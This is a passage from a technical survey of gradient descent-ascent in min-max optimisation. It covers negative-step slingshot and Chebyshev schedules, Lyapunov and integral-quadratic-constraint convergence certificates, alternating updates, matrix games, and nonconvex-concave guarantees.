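On f = xy, slow variation cannot help, because Sim-GDA with positive steps has ρ > 1 at every step. Shugart and Altschuler used determinants to rule out much more. The matrix at step k has the rows (1, −α(k)) and (β(k), 1), so

det M(k) = 1 + α(k)β(k).

With nonnegative step sizes, this determinant is at least 1. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so GDA never shrinks the area of a region of starting points. If GDA converged from every starting point, the product of the matrices would tend to zero, and so would its determinant, which is impossible because that determinant is always at least 1. GDA therefore converges, at best, from starting points on a single line. The argument covers decaying steps, cyclical steps and every step-size ratio, including ratios that change during training. It also covers alternating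 GDA, where each half-step has determinant 1.

The same approach shows what a working schedule needs:

- Some steps must be negative, by the argument above.
- The two players' steps must differ. If α(k) = β(k), the determinant is 1 + α(k)², which is at least 1 even for negative steps.
- The steps must vary over time. Constant steps with the same sign fail as before, and constant steps with opposite signs give the eigenvalues 1 ± √|αβ|, one of which exceeds 1.

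These requirements apply to real step sizes on every bilinear problem xᵀBy with B ≠ 0, because each nonzero singular value σ of B gives a determinant of 1 + α(k)β(k)σ².

The theorem concerns step sizes fixed in advance. Positive step sizes chosen using the current point can do better. From (1, 1), an x step with α = 1.01 followed by a y step with β = 99 leads to (−0.01, 0.01), which is a hundred times closer to the equilibrium. From (1, −1), the same step sizes lead to (2.01, 197.99), so a method has to use the current point to decide when to take them.

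### Two steps that nearly cancel

Shugart and Altschuler's solution, which they call a slingshot schedule, meets all these requirements. On bilinear problems it repeats pairs of steps:

first step: α = h, β = −h; second step: α = −h, β = h.

In the first step both players move to lower f, and in the second both move to raise it. One player is therefore always moving backwards. The two update matrices have the rows (I, −hB), (−hBᵀ, I) and (I, hB), (hBᵀ, I). In their product the terms ±hB cancel, leaving

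x(k+2) = (I − h²BBᵀ) x(k)

y(k+2) = (I − h²BᵀB) y(k).

Every two steps multiply each component with singular value σ by 1 − h²σ², so the component shrinks as long as 0 < h²σ² < 2. On xy with h = 0.1, the point (1, 1) goes to (0.9, 0.9) and then to (0.99, 0.99). The point (1, −1) first moves away from the origin to (1.1, −1.1), but the next step brings it to (0.99, −0.99).

Shugart and Altschuler compare this to parallel parking, where driving forwards and backwards at slightly different angles moves a car sideways. The sideways direction here is downhill on

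½‖∇f‖²,

a function that both players can lower together. On bilinear problems, one slingshot pair is exactly one gradient descent step of size h² on it. The choice of h therefore becomes a classical problem: how to choose step sizes when minimising a convex quadratic.

### The Chebyshev schedule

Suppose all nonzero singular values of B lie between σmin and σmax, and let s = σmax/σmin. (Shugart and Altschuler's κ is s² here.) With the best constant h, each pair of steps multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most (s² − 1)/(s² + 1).

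Varying h from pair to pair is much faster. After T pairs with sizes h₁, …, h_T, a component with singular value σ has been multiplied by p(σ²), where

p(λ) = (1 − h₁²λ)(1 − h₂²λ) ⋯ (1 − h_T²λ).

The best schedule makes the largest value of |p| between m = σmin² and M = σmax² as small as possible, subject to p(0) = 1. The answer is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, which spreads its error evenly over the interval. Its roots are

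r_t = (M + m)/2 + ((M − m)/2) cos((2t − 1)π/(2T)), for t = 1, …, T,

and the step sizes are h_t = 1/√r_t. With q = (s − 1)/(s + 1), the distance after T pairs is at most

2qᵀ/(1 + q²ᵀ)

times the initial distance, where the superscript T is the number of pairs and not a transpose. For singular values between 0.1 and 1, a tenfold reduction takes 30 steps, compared with about 230 for the best constant h. In general the number of steps grows like s instead of s².

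No other first-order method that moves x only along combinations of past x-gradients, and y only along combinations of past y-gradients, has a better worst-case guarantee on these problems. This class of methods includes extragradient, a standard remedy for cycling. In extragradient, each player takes a trial step, then moves from the original point using the gradients at the trial point.

The order of the pairs does not matter in exact arithmetic, but it does on a computer, because several long pairs in a row can magnify rounding errors before the short ones suppress them. For eight pairs and singular values between 0.1 and 1, h ranges from 1.005 to 7.16, so the longest pair multiplies a component with σ = 1 by about −50 and the shortest by about −0.01. In tests with 512 steps, Shugart and Altschuler found some orders extremely unstable even at unusually high precision. They recommend an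 order from quadratic minimisation that mixes long and short pairs. For four pairs numbered from shortest to longest, it is 1, 4, 2, 3.

The method extends to all convex-concave quadratics. Let H be the full matrix of second derivatives, with rows (C, B) and (Bᵀ, −A). A step with α = h and β = −h multiplies the displacement from the equilibrium by I − hH, and the reverse step multiplies it by I + hH. On x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2, H² is 101 times the identity, so a single pair with h = 1/√101 ≈ 0.0995 reaches the equilibrium exactly. For L-smooth convex-concave quadratics in general, a Chebyshev schedule of N steps, with N even, guarantees

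‖∇f(z(N))‖ ≤ L‖z(0) − z*‖/(N + 1),

which is again the best possible bound for first-order methods.

*Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) traces part of this advantage to the asymmetry between the players. A symmetric method, which treats both players alike, uses the matrix with rows (C, B) and (−Bᵀ, A), whose eigenvalues can lie anywhere in a half-disc of the complex plane. H has real eigenvalues, and a polynomial can be smaller on an interval than on a half-disc that contains a rotated copy of that interval. On convex-concave quadratics, every symmetric first-order method has a worst-case error at least 2.6 times that of the slingshot schedule, up to terms that vanish as the number of steps grows. On SC-SC quadratics, slingshot steps shrink the error at a rate of about exp(−N/κ), while no symmetric method can guarantee a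 rate better than about exp(−0.77N/κ).

### A different schedule for convex-concave problems

Equal and opposite steps fail on some convex-concave functions that are not quadratic. Take f = x²/2 for |x| ≤ 1 and f = |x| − ½ elsewhere. Far from the origin the gradient is constant, so the backward step exactly undoes the forward one and x never gets anywhere. Shugart and Altschuler therefore let the forward steps outweigh the backward ones. For each pair of steps, a coin toss decides between two options:

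| Coin | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | α = h, β = −h | α = 0, β = h |
| Tails | α = −h, β = h | α = h, β = 0 |

One player takes an ordinary step and skips the next, while the other steps backwards and then forwards. On xy with step size h, each pair of steps multiplies the average squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − h²/2 + h⁴/2, which is 0.99505 for h = 0.1.

To second order in h, the expected movement over a pair is half an ordinary GDA step of size h plus half a descent step of size h² on ½‖∇f‖². The descent step counteracts GDA's outward cycling on xy, and the GDA step keeps the iterates moving where the gradient has constant length and descent on ½‖∇f‖² stalls, as in the example above. Consensus optimisation, an existing GAN training method, combines the same two movements but computes the second-derivative term directly, whereas the slingshot schedule approximates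 it from ordinary gradients.

The convergence proof compares the squared distance to an equilibrium before and after a pair of steps, without relying on this approximation. To leading order in small h, the first step adds h²‖∇f‖² on average, because the first-order changes from moving along +∇f and −∇f cancel. The second step adds another h²‖∇f‖²/2. But both players have moved to lower f after heads and to raise it after tails, so the values of f in the two cases differ by about 2h‖∇f‖². Because f is convex in x and concave in y, this difference reduces the squared distance by 2h²‖∇f‖². The squared distance therefore falls by h²‖∇f‖²/2 per pair on average.

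For L-smooth convex-concave f and h < 1/(3L), summing over T pairs shows that the expected squared gradient length, averaged over the starting points of the pairs, is at most

2‖z(0) − z*‖² / (h²(1 − 3Lh)T).

With the best choice, h = 2/(9L), the bound is 121.5 L²‖z(0) − z*‖²/T. This 1/T rate matches extragradient's but is slower than the 1/T² rate that the Chebyshev schedule achieves on quadratics. The theorem applies to the best iterate or to one drawn at random, but not necessarily to the last. Unlike the older convergence results for GDA, it does not involve averaging parameters.

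On SC-SC problems the last iterate converges too. With h = 1/(3L), each pair multiplies the expected squared distance by at most 1 − 1/(3κ), so the number of steps needed grows like κ. Sim-GDA with equal constant step sizes needs on the order of κ² steps.

### Beyond convex-concave problems

For nonconvex-nonconcave problems, Shugart and Altschuler claim only local convergence, with no rate. The result holds for very small steps, where the schedule behaves almost like consensus optimisation and so has the same local guarantee. They leave nonconvex-concave problems, constraints and noisy gradients open. It is also unknown whether the last iterate converges on convex-concave problems and whether the schedule works without the coin.

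Lowering ‖∇f‖² can be undesirable when f is not convex-concave. On any quadratic with nonsingular H, the equal-and-opposite schedule with small enough h converges to the stationary point, whatever its type. For f = (y² − x²)/2, it converges to the origin, where the minimising player is at a maximum and the maximising player is at a minimum. Convergence alone would therefore be weak evidence that a network trained this way is good.

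Random batches are another difficulty because the schedule depends on a delicate cancellation. Suppose we use equal and opposite steps of size h on xy, and each gradient has independent noise of variance v. Each pair of steps then removes a fraction of about 2h² of each coordinate's variance and adds about 2h²v, so the variance settles near v, however small h is. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a strongly convex loss, by contrast, smaller steps reduce the remaining error.

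All of Shugart and Altschuler's plotted runs are on bilinear problems, and their later paper on quadratics is theoretical. In *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026) kept constant positive steps and alternating updates but subtracted half of each player's previous movement from its next one. They proved that this converges on all smooth convex-concave problems, at the same order of speed as the slingshot schedule. The determinant argument does not rule out this method because each update also depends on the previous point. In *Accelerating Min-Max Optimization via Power-Law Stepsizes*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) used only positive steps, but in extragradient instead of GDA. On bilinear problems, occasional very long steps reduced the guaranteed bound on gradient length after N iterations from order N^(−1/2) to nearly N^(−2/3), or to nearly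 1/N when the trial step and the actual step differ in size. None of this work tests slingshot steps on a neural network.

Negative steps do not seem to offer a similar benefit when there is only one player. *Improved Gradient Descent Lower Bounds Beyond Nesterov* (2026) shows that its limits on the speed of gradient descent also apply to schedules with negative steps. *Exact Theory and Optimal Stepsizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) does the same for smooth convex minimisation with noisy gradients, by showing that setting the negative steps to zero gives a worst-case bound that is at least as good.

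## Certificates for convex-concave problems from any start

Eigenvalues describe GDA only where its update is linear or close to linear. To prove that it converges on a nonlinear problem from any start, we need a Lyapunov function, a nonnegative quantity that falls along every trajectory and is zero only at the target. The squared distance to the equilibrium is the simplest candidate, and it works for Sim-GDA on SC-SC problems.

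### Why the squared distance falls

Collect the two gradients into one field, F(z) = (∇ₓf(z), −∇ᵧf(z)). Sim-GDA with equal steps η is then z(k+1) = z(k) − ηF(z(k)). The field is μ-strongly monotone if

⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ μ‖z − z′‖² for all z and z′.

The monotonicity inequality holds whenever f is μ-strongly convex in x and μ-strongly concave in y. Strong convexity bounds f(x′, y) from below by the tangent at (x, y), and f(x, y′) by the tangent at (x′, y′). Strong concavity bounds f(x, y′) from above by the tangent at (x, y), and f(x′, y) by the tangent at (x′, y′). Adding the four inequalities cancels all values of f and leaves the monotonicity inequality.

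Now let z* be the equilibrium, where F(z*) = 0, and expand the squared distance after one step:

‖z(k+1) − z*‖² = ‖z(k) − z*‖² − 2η⟨F(z(k)), z(k) − z*⟩ + η²‖F(z(k))‖².

Monotonicity makes the middle term at least 2ημ‖z(k) − z*‖² in size, and L-smoothness makes the last at most η²L²‖z(k) − z*‖². Hence

‖z(k+1) − z*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²) ‖z(k) − z*‖².

The factor is below 1 for 0 < η < 2μ/L². It is smallest at η = μ/L², where it equals 1 − 1/κ², so reducing the distance to a fraction ε of its initial value takes at most κ² ln(1/ε²) steps. No constant η gives a better guarantee over the whole class, because both inequalities are equalities for f = μx²/2 + bxy − μy²/2 with b² = L² − μ². The worked quadratic x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2 has this form, and the bound equals its best rate of 100/101.

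A spectral radius below 1 at an equilibrium guarantees convergence only from some neighbourhood of unknown size, and the distance to the equilibrium may grow at first. The inequality above holds at every point, so Sim-GDA converges from any start and the distance never rises. If the step size η(k) varies during training but stays at or below μ/L², the squared distance is at most exp(−μ Σ η(k)) times its initial value. Sim-GDA therefore still converges to the equilibrium with a learning rate that decays to zero, provided that the step sizes sum to infinity.

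### Integral quadratic constraints

Algorithms with memory rarely have such an obvious Lyapunov function. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Analysis of First-Order Methods for Smooth Games*, automated the search with a tool from control engineering called integral quadratic constraints. They split the algorithm into two parts that feed each other. A linear system stores the past points and chooses where to evaluate the gradient, and the unknown nonlinear field F returns u = F(z). The analysis then replaces F by quadratic inequalities that every field in the class satisfies. With d = z − z*, these are

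L²‖d‖² − ‖u‖² ≥ 0 and ⟨u, d⟩ − μ‖d‖² ≥ 0.

Let V be a candidate Lyapunov function, quadratic in the algorithm's stored state, and let c be the factor by which it should shrink. We look for multipliers λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 such that

V(next) − c V(now) + λ₁(L²‖d‖² − ‖u‖²) + 2λ₂(⟨u, d⟩ − μ‖d‖²) ≤ 0

for all states and all u, including values of u that no field in the class would return. For a field in the class, the two bracketed terms are nonnegative, so V(next) ≤ c V(now).

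The left side is a quadratic form, so it is never positive if and only if its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. For a fixed c, this condition is a linear matrix inequality in the coefficients of V and the multipliers. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, can check whether a solution exists, and bisection finds the smallest c for which one does. The size of the matrix depends on the algorithm's memory, not on the number of parameters in x and y.

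For Sim-GDA, take V = ‖d‖². The matrix has the rows

(1 − c + λ₁L² − 2λ₂μ, λ₂ − η) and (λ₂ − η, η² − λ₁).

With λ₁ = η² and λ₂ = η, every entry except the first is zero, and the condition becomes c ≥ 1 − 2ημ + η²L². No other multipliers allow a smaller c. The program's solution therefore gives the short proof above, and the multipliers are the weights on the inequalities in that proof.

Convergence is harder to certify for the optimistic gradient method, which steps along 2F(z(k)) − F(z(k−1)). At its usual step size of 1/(4L), the two inequalities alone did not certify convergence even for very small κ. When Zhang, Bao and colleagues added inequalities relating F at consecutive points, the certified number of steps was of order κ. These certificates are numerical, computed for one κ at a time. They can also be pessimistic, because a sequence of points and gradients can satisfy all the inequalities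 without coming from any field.

### Fields that change over time

The first two inequalities each involve only a single step, so the field Fₖ can differ from step to step. Suppose that each Fₖ is μ-strongly monotone and L-Lipschitz (its values change by at most L times the distance moved) and that all of them vanish at the same z*. Then each step of Sim-GDA with η = μ/L² multiplies the squared distance to z* by at most 1 − 1/κ². The squared distance is therefore a common Lyapunov function for this nonlinear time-varying system.

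Zhang, Bao and colleagues proved that these two inequalities can't yield a smaller factor for any algorithm that combines a finite number of stored values linearly with constant coefficients. This class includes momentum and optimism, so neither improves the bound. The theorem concerns the best rate that quadratic Lyapunov functions can certify, so another algorithm might still be faster. It doesn't cover step-size schedules or alternating half-steps.

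The shared equilibrium is a strong assumption. If z* instead moves by up to Δ per step, each step multiplies the distance to z* by at most √(1 − 1/κ²) and then adds at most Δ. In the long run, Sim-GDA stays within 2κ²Δ of the moving equilibrium, which for κ = 10 is 200 times the drift per step.

Noise that disappears at the equilibrium does less harm. If the mean squared length of the noisy gradient is at most ν‖F(z)‖², the same expansion gives a factor of 1 − 1/(νκ²) with η = μ/(νL²). The optimistic method is more sensitive to this noise. At ν = 10, its certified step count was again close to order κ² because it compares gradients from two different random batches. Evaluating both gradients on the same batch brought the count back to order κ.

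### Alternating updates: local and global rates

Squared distance is the wrong certificate for Alt-GDA because it can rise at first even when the method converges quickly, as happens on the worked quadratic.

On that quadratic, the coupling did not affect the modulus of Alt-GDA's complex eigenvalues. Zhang, Wang and colleagues proved a corresponding bound for SC-SC problems in any dimension: ρ ≤ 1 − 1/(2κ) at η = 1/(2L). Their comparable bound for Sim-GDA is 1 − 1/(4κ²), where L bounds each block of second derivatives separately. So Alt-GDA needs on the order of κ steps near an equilibrium, compared with κ² for Sim-GDA. They call Alt-GDA's rate near-optimal because a known lower bound for first-order methods is also of order κ.

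Lee and colleagues asked how much of this advantage remains from an arbitrary start. They use three condition numbers,

κₓ = Lₓ/μₓ, κᵧ = Lᵧ/μᵧ and κₓᵧ = Lₓᵧ/√(μₓμᵧ),

where Lₓ and Lᵧ bound the curvature of each player's own problem and Lₓᵧ bounds the coupling. Up to a factor of log(1/ε), the numbers of steps are of order

Sim-GDA: κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ²

Alt-GDA: κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ(√κₓ + √κᵧ).

The first count is exact in order, because Sim-GDA needs that many iterations on one six-variable function with any constant step sizes. The second is an upper bound. When coupling is weak, both reduce to κₓ + κᵧ, the iteration count of ordinary gradient descent on the two separate problems. If all three condition numbers equal κ, the counts become κ² and κ^1.5.

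For Alt-GDA the proof adds up two weighted distances, one before and one after the x move:

Ψ(k) = V(x(k), y(k)) + V(x(k+1), y(k)) − α(1 − αLₓ)‖∇ₓf(x(k), y(k))‖²,

V(x, y) = (1/α − μₓ)‖x − x*‖² + (1/β − μᵧ)‖y − y*‖².

The formula is less arbitrary than it looks. On f = xy, where μₓ, μᵧ and Lₓ are all zero, substituting x(k+1) = x − αy gives

Ψ = 2(x²/α + y²/β − xy),

which is twice the quantity that Alt-GDA conserves on its ellipses. With enough curvature relative to the step sizes, this conserved quantity turns into one that falls at every step.

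The theorem's constants are conservative. On the worked quadratic, the largest step sizes it allows are α = β = 0.05, which make Ψ fall by at least 2.6% per step. In the long run, that guarantees a tenfold reduction in distance about every 180 steps. The method actually takes 45 steps at this step size, while Sim-GDA takes 460 at its best step size.

Lee and colleagues also counted gradient computations on random quadratics with 100 variables per player, after tuning each method's step sizes:

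| κₓ = κᵧ = κₓᵧ | Target squared distance | Sim-GDA | Alt-GDA | Extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 1,974 | 106 | 134 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | about 104,000 | 568 | 309 |

The second target requires about half as many tenfold reductions. After adjusting for this, a tenfold increase in the condition numbers multiplied the iterations needed by roughly 100 for Sim-GDA and roughly 11 for Alt-GDA. These ratios match the local orders κ² and κ, as expected on quadratics, where local rates hold everywhere.

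It is not known whether Alt-GDA needs more than order κ steps on other SC-SC functions. Lee and colleagues conjecture that it does. Their computer-assisted estimate of the worst case grew like κ^1.4, but their method can overestimate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used integral quadratic constraints to certify numerically that order κ steps suffice globally for problems of the form g(x) + xᵀBy − h(y), with g and h strongly convex and smooth. Local and global rates can differ. For example, Polyak's momentum speeds up gradient descent on convex quadratics, but, as Shugart and colleagues recount, later work showed that the same acceleration does not extend to convex functions in general.

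Small changes to Alt-GDA do give a global rate of order κ. Shugart and colleagues prove that their negative-momentum method, with steps of 1/(5L), satisfies

‖z(T) − z*‖² ≤ 6(1 − 1/(5κ))ᵀ ‖z(0) − z*‖²,

where the superscript T is the number of steps. Their Lyapunov function is quadratic in the positions, the gradients and the last movements, and they found it with the help of semidefinite programming. With simultaneous updates, negative momentum needs on the order of κ^1.5 steps.

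Lee and colleagues instead changed where each player evaluates its gradient. In their method, Alex-GDA, the maximising player uses a point beyond x(k+1) on the line from x(k), and the minimising player does the same with y. Alex-GDA needs on the order of κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ steps and also converges on bilinear problems. Extragradient's step count is of no better order, and it computes twice as many gradients per step.

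### Alternation in matrix games

In a finite matrix game, x and y list the probabilities of each player's actions, and f = xᵀBy is the expected payoff to the maximising player. After every gradient step, the player moves to the nearest valid list of probabilities. The usual measure of error is the duality gap, the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best response. For Sim-GDA, the duality gap of the averaged iterates after T steps has a known bound of order 1/√T.

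Alternation improves this to 1/T. The relevant energy is again the conserved quantity on the ellipses, now for a general matrix and multiplied by η:

E = ‖x − x*‖² + ‖y − y*‖² − η(x − x*)ᵀB(y − y*).

The energy E stays constant without constraints but can change when an iterate hits the boundary of a constraint set. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) observed a rock-paper-scissors trajectory that first lost energy by colliding with the boundary, then settled into a cycle in the interior. They proved that the energy never rises if some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability and η is small enough. The gap of the averages is then at most (9 + 4ηL)/(ηT), where L is the norm of B. For other games, in which collisions can add energy, they proved a 1/T rate only from starts close to an equilibrium.

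Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, removed both restrictions. They write the change in energy as

E(t+1) − E(t) = R(t) − D(t),

where R(t) ≥ 0 comes from collisions and D(t) ≥ 0 is dissipation. For small steps they prove that R(t) ≤ S(t) − S(t+1) + D(t)/2, where S is a bounded quantity. Summing both relations over T steps and eliminating D gives

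R(0) + … + R(T−1) ≤ 2(S(0) − S(T)) + E(0) − E(T).

The right side is bounded however long the game lasts, which is enough for the 1/T rate. The argument was developed with the help of the language model GPT 5.6 Sol and checked in the proof language Lean.

The theorem bounds the gap by 15/(2ηT) for every η up to δ/(2√2 L). Here δ is either the lowest probability that a suitable equilibrium gives to any action it uses or 1/L times the smallest payoff disadvantage of any action it does not use, whichever is smaller. In rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, δ = 1/3 and L = √3, so the largest allowed step gives a bound of about 110/T. A game with a rarely used action or a nearly optimal unused one has a small δ and therefore a much weaker guarantee.

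These results apply to averages of the iterates, and the last iterate may never approach the equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the two players choose their first action with probabilities ½ + a and ½ + b, the payoff is 4ab, which is the bilinear problem again. Nan, Kroer and colleagues show that, starting from a = 1/4 and b = 0, the gap of the last iterate stays at or above 1/2 for every η up to 1/2, while the gap of the averages is at most 5/(4ηT).

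### An algorithm designed from an energy argument

Energy can also guide the design of a new method. Zheng, Loizou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissipative Gradient Descent Ascent Method*, add friction to remove the energy, here the squared distance to the equilibrium, that Sim-GDA gains at every step on f = xy. Friction proportional to z would pull the iterates towards the origin, which in general is not the equilibrium. They therefore let a second variable ẑ follow z slowly and apply friction to the difference:

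z(k+1) = z(k) − ηF(z(k)) − s(z(k) − ẑ(k))

ẑ(k+1) = ẑ(k) + s(z(k) − ẑ(k)).

At a fixed point, ẑ = z, so F(z) = 0 and the equilibria are unchanged. Elsewhere, the friction damps oscillation because ẑ lags behind z. Like Sim-GDA, the method computes one gradient per player per step, but it stores twice as many variables.

On bilinear problems with a square, invertible B, setting s = 1/2 and η = 1/σmax multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − σmin²/(4σmax²) per step in the long run, where σmin and σmax are the smallest and largest singular values of B. On SC-SC problems, Zheng and colleagues used integral quadratic constraints to obtain a factor of about 1 − 1/κ with s = 1/2 and η = 1/(L + μ). With these settings, the worked quadratic has ρ ≈ 0.78, so the error falls tenfold about every 9 steps.

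The energy ‖z − z*‖² + ‖ẑ − z*‖² does not fall at every step. If ẑ = z, the friction is zero and the next step is an ordinary Sim-GDA step, which can increase the distance. The SC-SC bound therefore needs a constant factor in front, which the published statement omits. In the published experiments on random bilinear and quadratic problems, the method needed fewer gradients than extragradient and the optimistic method. Those two methods used step sizes from worst-case theorems, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

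### Without monotonicity

The proof for Sim-GDA requires ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ to be positive. For f = xy, this inner product is zero, so nothing offsets the term η²‖F(z)‖² and the distance to z* grows. For f = −x² + 5xy − y², which has a Stackelberg equilibrium at the origin, the inner product is 2y² − 2x². Sim-GDA with equal step sizes therefore moves away from the equilibrium wherever |x| > |y|, however small η is.

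This does not rule out every certificate. GDA converges to the origin at ratios r > 1, and any linear system with ρ < 1 has a quadratic Lyapunov function. But the coefficients of that function depend on the second derivatives at the equilibrium. In a nonlinear problem those derivatives vary from point to point, so a function that decreases near the equilibrium may increase elsewhere. For strongly monotone fields, the squared distance to the equilibrium serves as a certificate for the whole class, without knowledge of those derivatives.

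Many nonconvex problems have no global certificate. A strongly monotone field is zero at only one point, because two zeros would make the left side of the monotonicity inequality zero and the right side positive. A nonconvex f may have several stationary points, and GDA stays at any one where it starts. A function that is zero at only one of them therefore cannot decrease along every trajectory. A closed orbit also rules out a certificate, because the function would have to be lower after a full lap even though the iterate had returned to the same point.

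## Global guarantees when the minimising side is nonconvex

When a nonconvex problem has no global certificate, the primal function Φ can provide a weaker one if f is strongly concave in y. If y were always the best response to x, GDA would be gradient descent on Φ, and short steps would lower Φ until its gradient vanished. In practice, y lags. Lin, Jin and Jordan proved in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) that this lag does little harm if y moves much faster than x. Lin and colleagues simplified the proof in their 2025 paper.

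### Gradient descent on Φ with a lagging y

Let f be L-smooth and μ-strongly concave in y. Lin and colleagues also keep y inside a convex set of diameter D by moving it to the nearest point in the set after each ascent step.

The first step of the proof shows that the best response y*(x) cannot jump. If x moves by a distance d, the gradient in y changes by at most Ld. Strong concavity then limits the movement of the maximiser to Ld/μ = κd. Since ∇Φ(x) = ∇ₓf(x, y*(x)),

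‖∇Φ(x) − ∇Φ(x′)‖ ≤ L(‖x − x′‖ + κ‖x − x′‖) ≤ 2κL‖x − x′‖,

so Φ is 2κL-smooth. The order κL is the best possible, because Φ has curvature L(κ − 1) in the steep quadratic of Li and colleagues.

The second step bounds the squared tracking error, δ(k) = ‖y(k) − y*(x(k))‖². An ascent step with β = 1/L multiplies the squared distance to the old best response by at most 1 − 1/κ. But x moves too, and the best response can move κ times as far as x. Allowing for both effects gives

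δ(k+1) ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ)) δ(k) + 2κ³‖x(k+1) − x(k)‖².

The gradient that x follows differs from ∇Φ by at most L√δ(k), so the last term is at most 4κ³α²(L²δ(k) + ‖∇Φ(x(k))‖²).

The third step uses the smoothness of Φ. For α up to 1/(32κL),

Φ(x(k+1)) ≤ Φ(x(k)) − (7α/16)‖∇Φ(x(k))‖² + (9α/16)L²δ(k).

The tracking error can therefore cancel some of the descent. If α ≤ 1/(4κ²L), summing the tracking inequality over the run gives Σδ(k) ≤ 4κδ(0) + 16κ⁴α² Σ‖∇Φ(x(k))‖². Substituting this into the descent inequality shows that the method makes net progress on Φ if 9κ⁴L²α² < 7/16, or α < 0.22/(κ²L). With β = 1/L, the ratio r must then exceed about 4.5κ².

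The smoothness of Φ alone would allow a ratio of order κ, which is also enough near an equilibrium. The extra factor of κ comes from the tracking error. Ha (2026) showed in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* that fixed ratios of smaller order than κ² can fail when the objective satisfies only the PŁ inequality in y, so the extra factor is needed at least in that case.

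Lin and colleagues choose α = 1/(16(κ+1)²L), so r = 16(κ+1)². Adding up the descent inequality over K steps bounds the average of ‖∇Φ(x(k))‖² by

(40(κ+1)²LΔ + 6κL²D²)/K,

where Δ = Φ(x(0)) − min Φ. GDA thus reaches a gradient of length ε within order κ²/ε² steps. These numbers can be large. For κ = 10 the ratio is 1,936, and with L = Δ = D = 1 the bound for ε = 0.01 is 49 million steps. For κ = 100 it is 4.1 billion. In their own experiments on robust logistic regression, Lin and colleagues tuned r among 10, 100 and 1,000.

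### Why the last iterate is not covered

If the average of the squared gradient norms is at most ε², at least one iterate has a gradient norm of at most ε, and an iterate drawn uniformly at random has an expected squared gradient norm of at most ε². The last iterate could still have a much larger gradient, because one large term barely changes the average over a long run. The descent inequality also allows Φ to rise at steps where y is far from maximising the objective for the current x.

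With exact gradients, the sum of the squared norms of ∇Φ stays bounded over all of training, so ∇Φ tends to zero. But the proof gives no time after which it stays small, and x may not converge. For f = log(1 + e⁻ˣ) − y²/2, x grows forever while ∇Φ shrinks to zero. GDA can also stop at a maximum of Φ, as it does on cos x − y²/2 when it starts at the origin.

Noisy gradients make convergence harder because they keep y from fully reaching the maximiser for the current x. If each gradient averages M random samples of variance σ², the noise in y contributes up to order κσ²/M to the average squared gradient of Φ, and a longer run does not reduce this. Lin and colleagues therefore use batches of order κσ²/ε², for a total of order κ³/ε⁴ sampled gradients. With one sample per step, their bound on the total is of order κ³/ε⁵.

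### When Φ has kinks

If f is concave but not strongly concave in y, the best response can jump as x changes. For f = y cos x with y between −1 and 1, it switches from 1 to −1 as x passes π/2. The distance from y to the best response is then not a useful measure of tracking error, so Lin and colleagues use the gap Φ(x(k)) − f(x(k), y(k)) instead. They assume that f changes by at most G times the distance x moves.

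To bound this gap, they divide the run into blocks of B steps and compare y with a fixed point, the best response to x at the start of the block. Longer blocks give y more time to catch up with that point, but x also moves further, which makes the point out of date. The average gap is at most

αG²(B + 1) + LD²/(2B),

plus a term that vanishes in long runs. The best block length makes this of order GD√(Lα).

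The proof also needs a replacement for the gradient of Φ. If f = xy with y between −1 and 1, then Φ(x) = |x|. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so requiring a small slope would mean requiring x = 0 exactly. The Moreau envelope, the smoothed copy of Φ defined earlier, avoids this problem. L-smoothness limits how sharply f can curve downward in x, so adding (L/2)‖x‖² makes f convex in x for each y. Φ plus the same term is the maximum of these convex functions over y, so it is also convex. Therefore Φ(w) + L‖w − x‖² has a unique minimiser x̂ over w, and the envelope's gradient at x is 2L(x − x̂).

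If this gradient has length at most ε, then x is within ε/(2L) of the point x̂, where Φ has a subgradient of length at most ε. At a kink in one dimension, every slope between those on the two sides is a subgradient. For Φ = |x| and L = 1, the envelope equals x² when |x| ≤ 1/2. Its gradient there is 2x, so for ε ≤ 1, every x within ε/2 of zero has an envelope gradient of length at most ε.

In each GDA step, one term lowers the envelope by about α/4 times its squared gradient norm, and another raises it by at most 2αL times the gap, apart from a smaller error. To reach a gradient norm of ε, the gap must therefore be of order ε²/L, which requires α to be of order ε⁴. Convergence then takes order 1/(αε²) steps, or 1/ε⁶. Since β stays at 1/L, the ratio r = β/α is of order 1/ε⁴. With L = G = D = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's ratio is about 41 million and its step count is roughly 33 billion.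 With noisy gradients, the number of steps rises to order 1/ε⁸, though one sample per step is enough.

These guarantees allow y to cycle indefinitely, as it does in the same bounded problem, xy with y between −1 and 1. With α = 0.0001 and β = 1, Sim-GDA drives x from 1 to near zero. After that, y swings from −1 to 1 and back about every 630 steps, while x stays within about 0.01 of zero. In general the amplitude of x is about 1/√r, so a large enough r makes x as nearly stationary as desired, but y still cycles.

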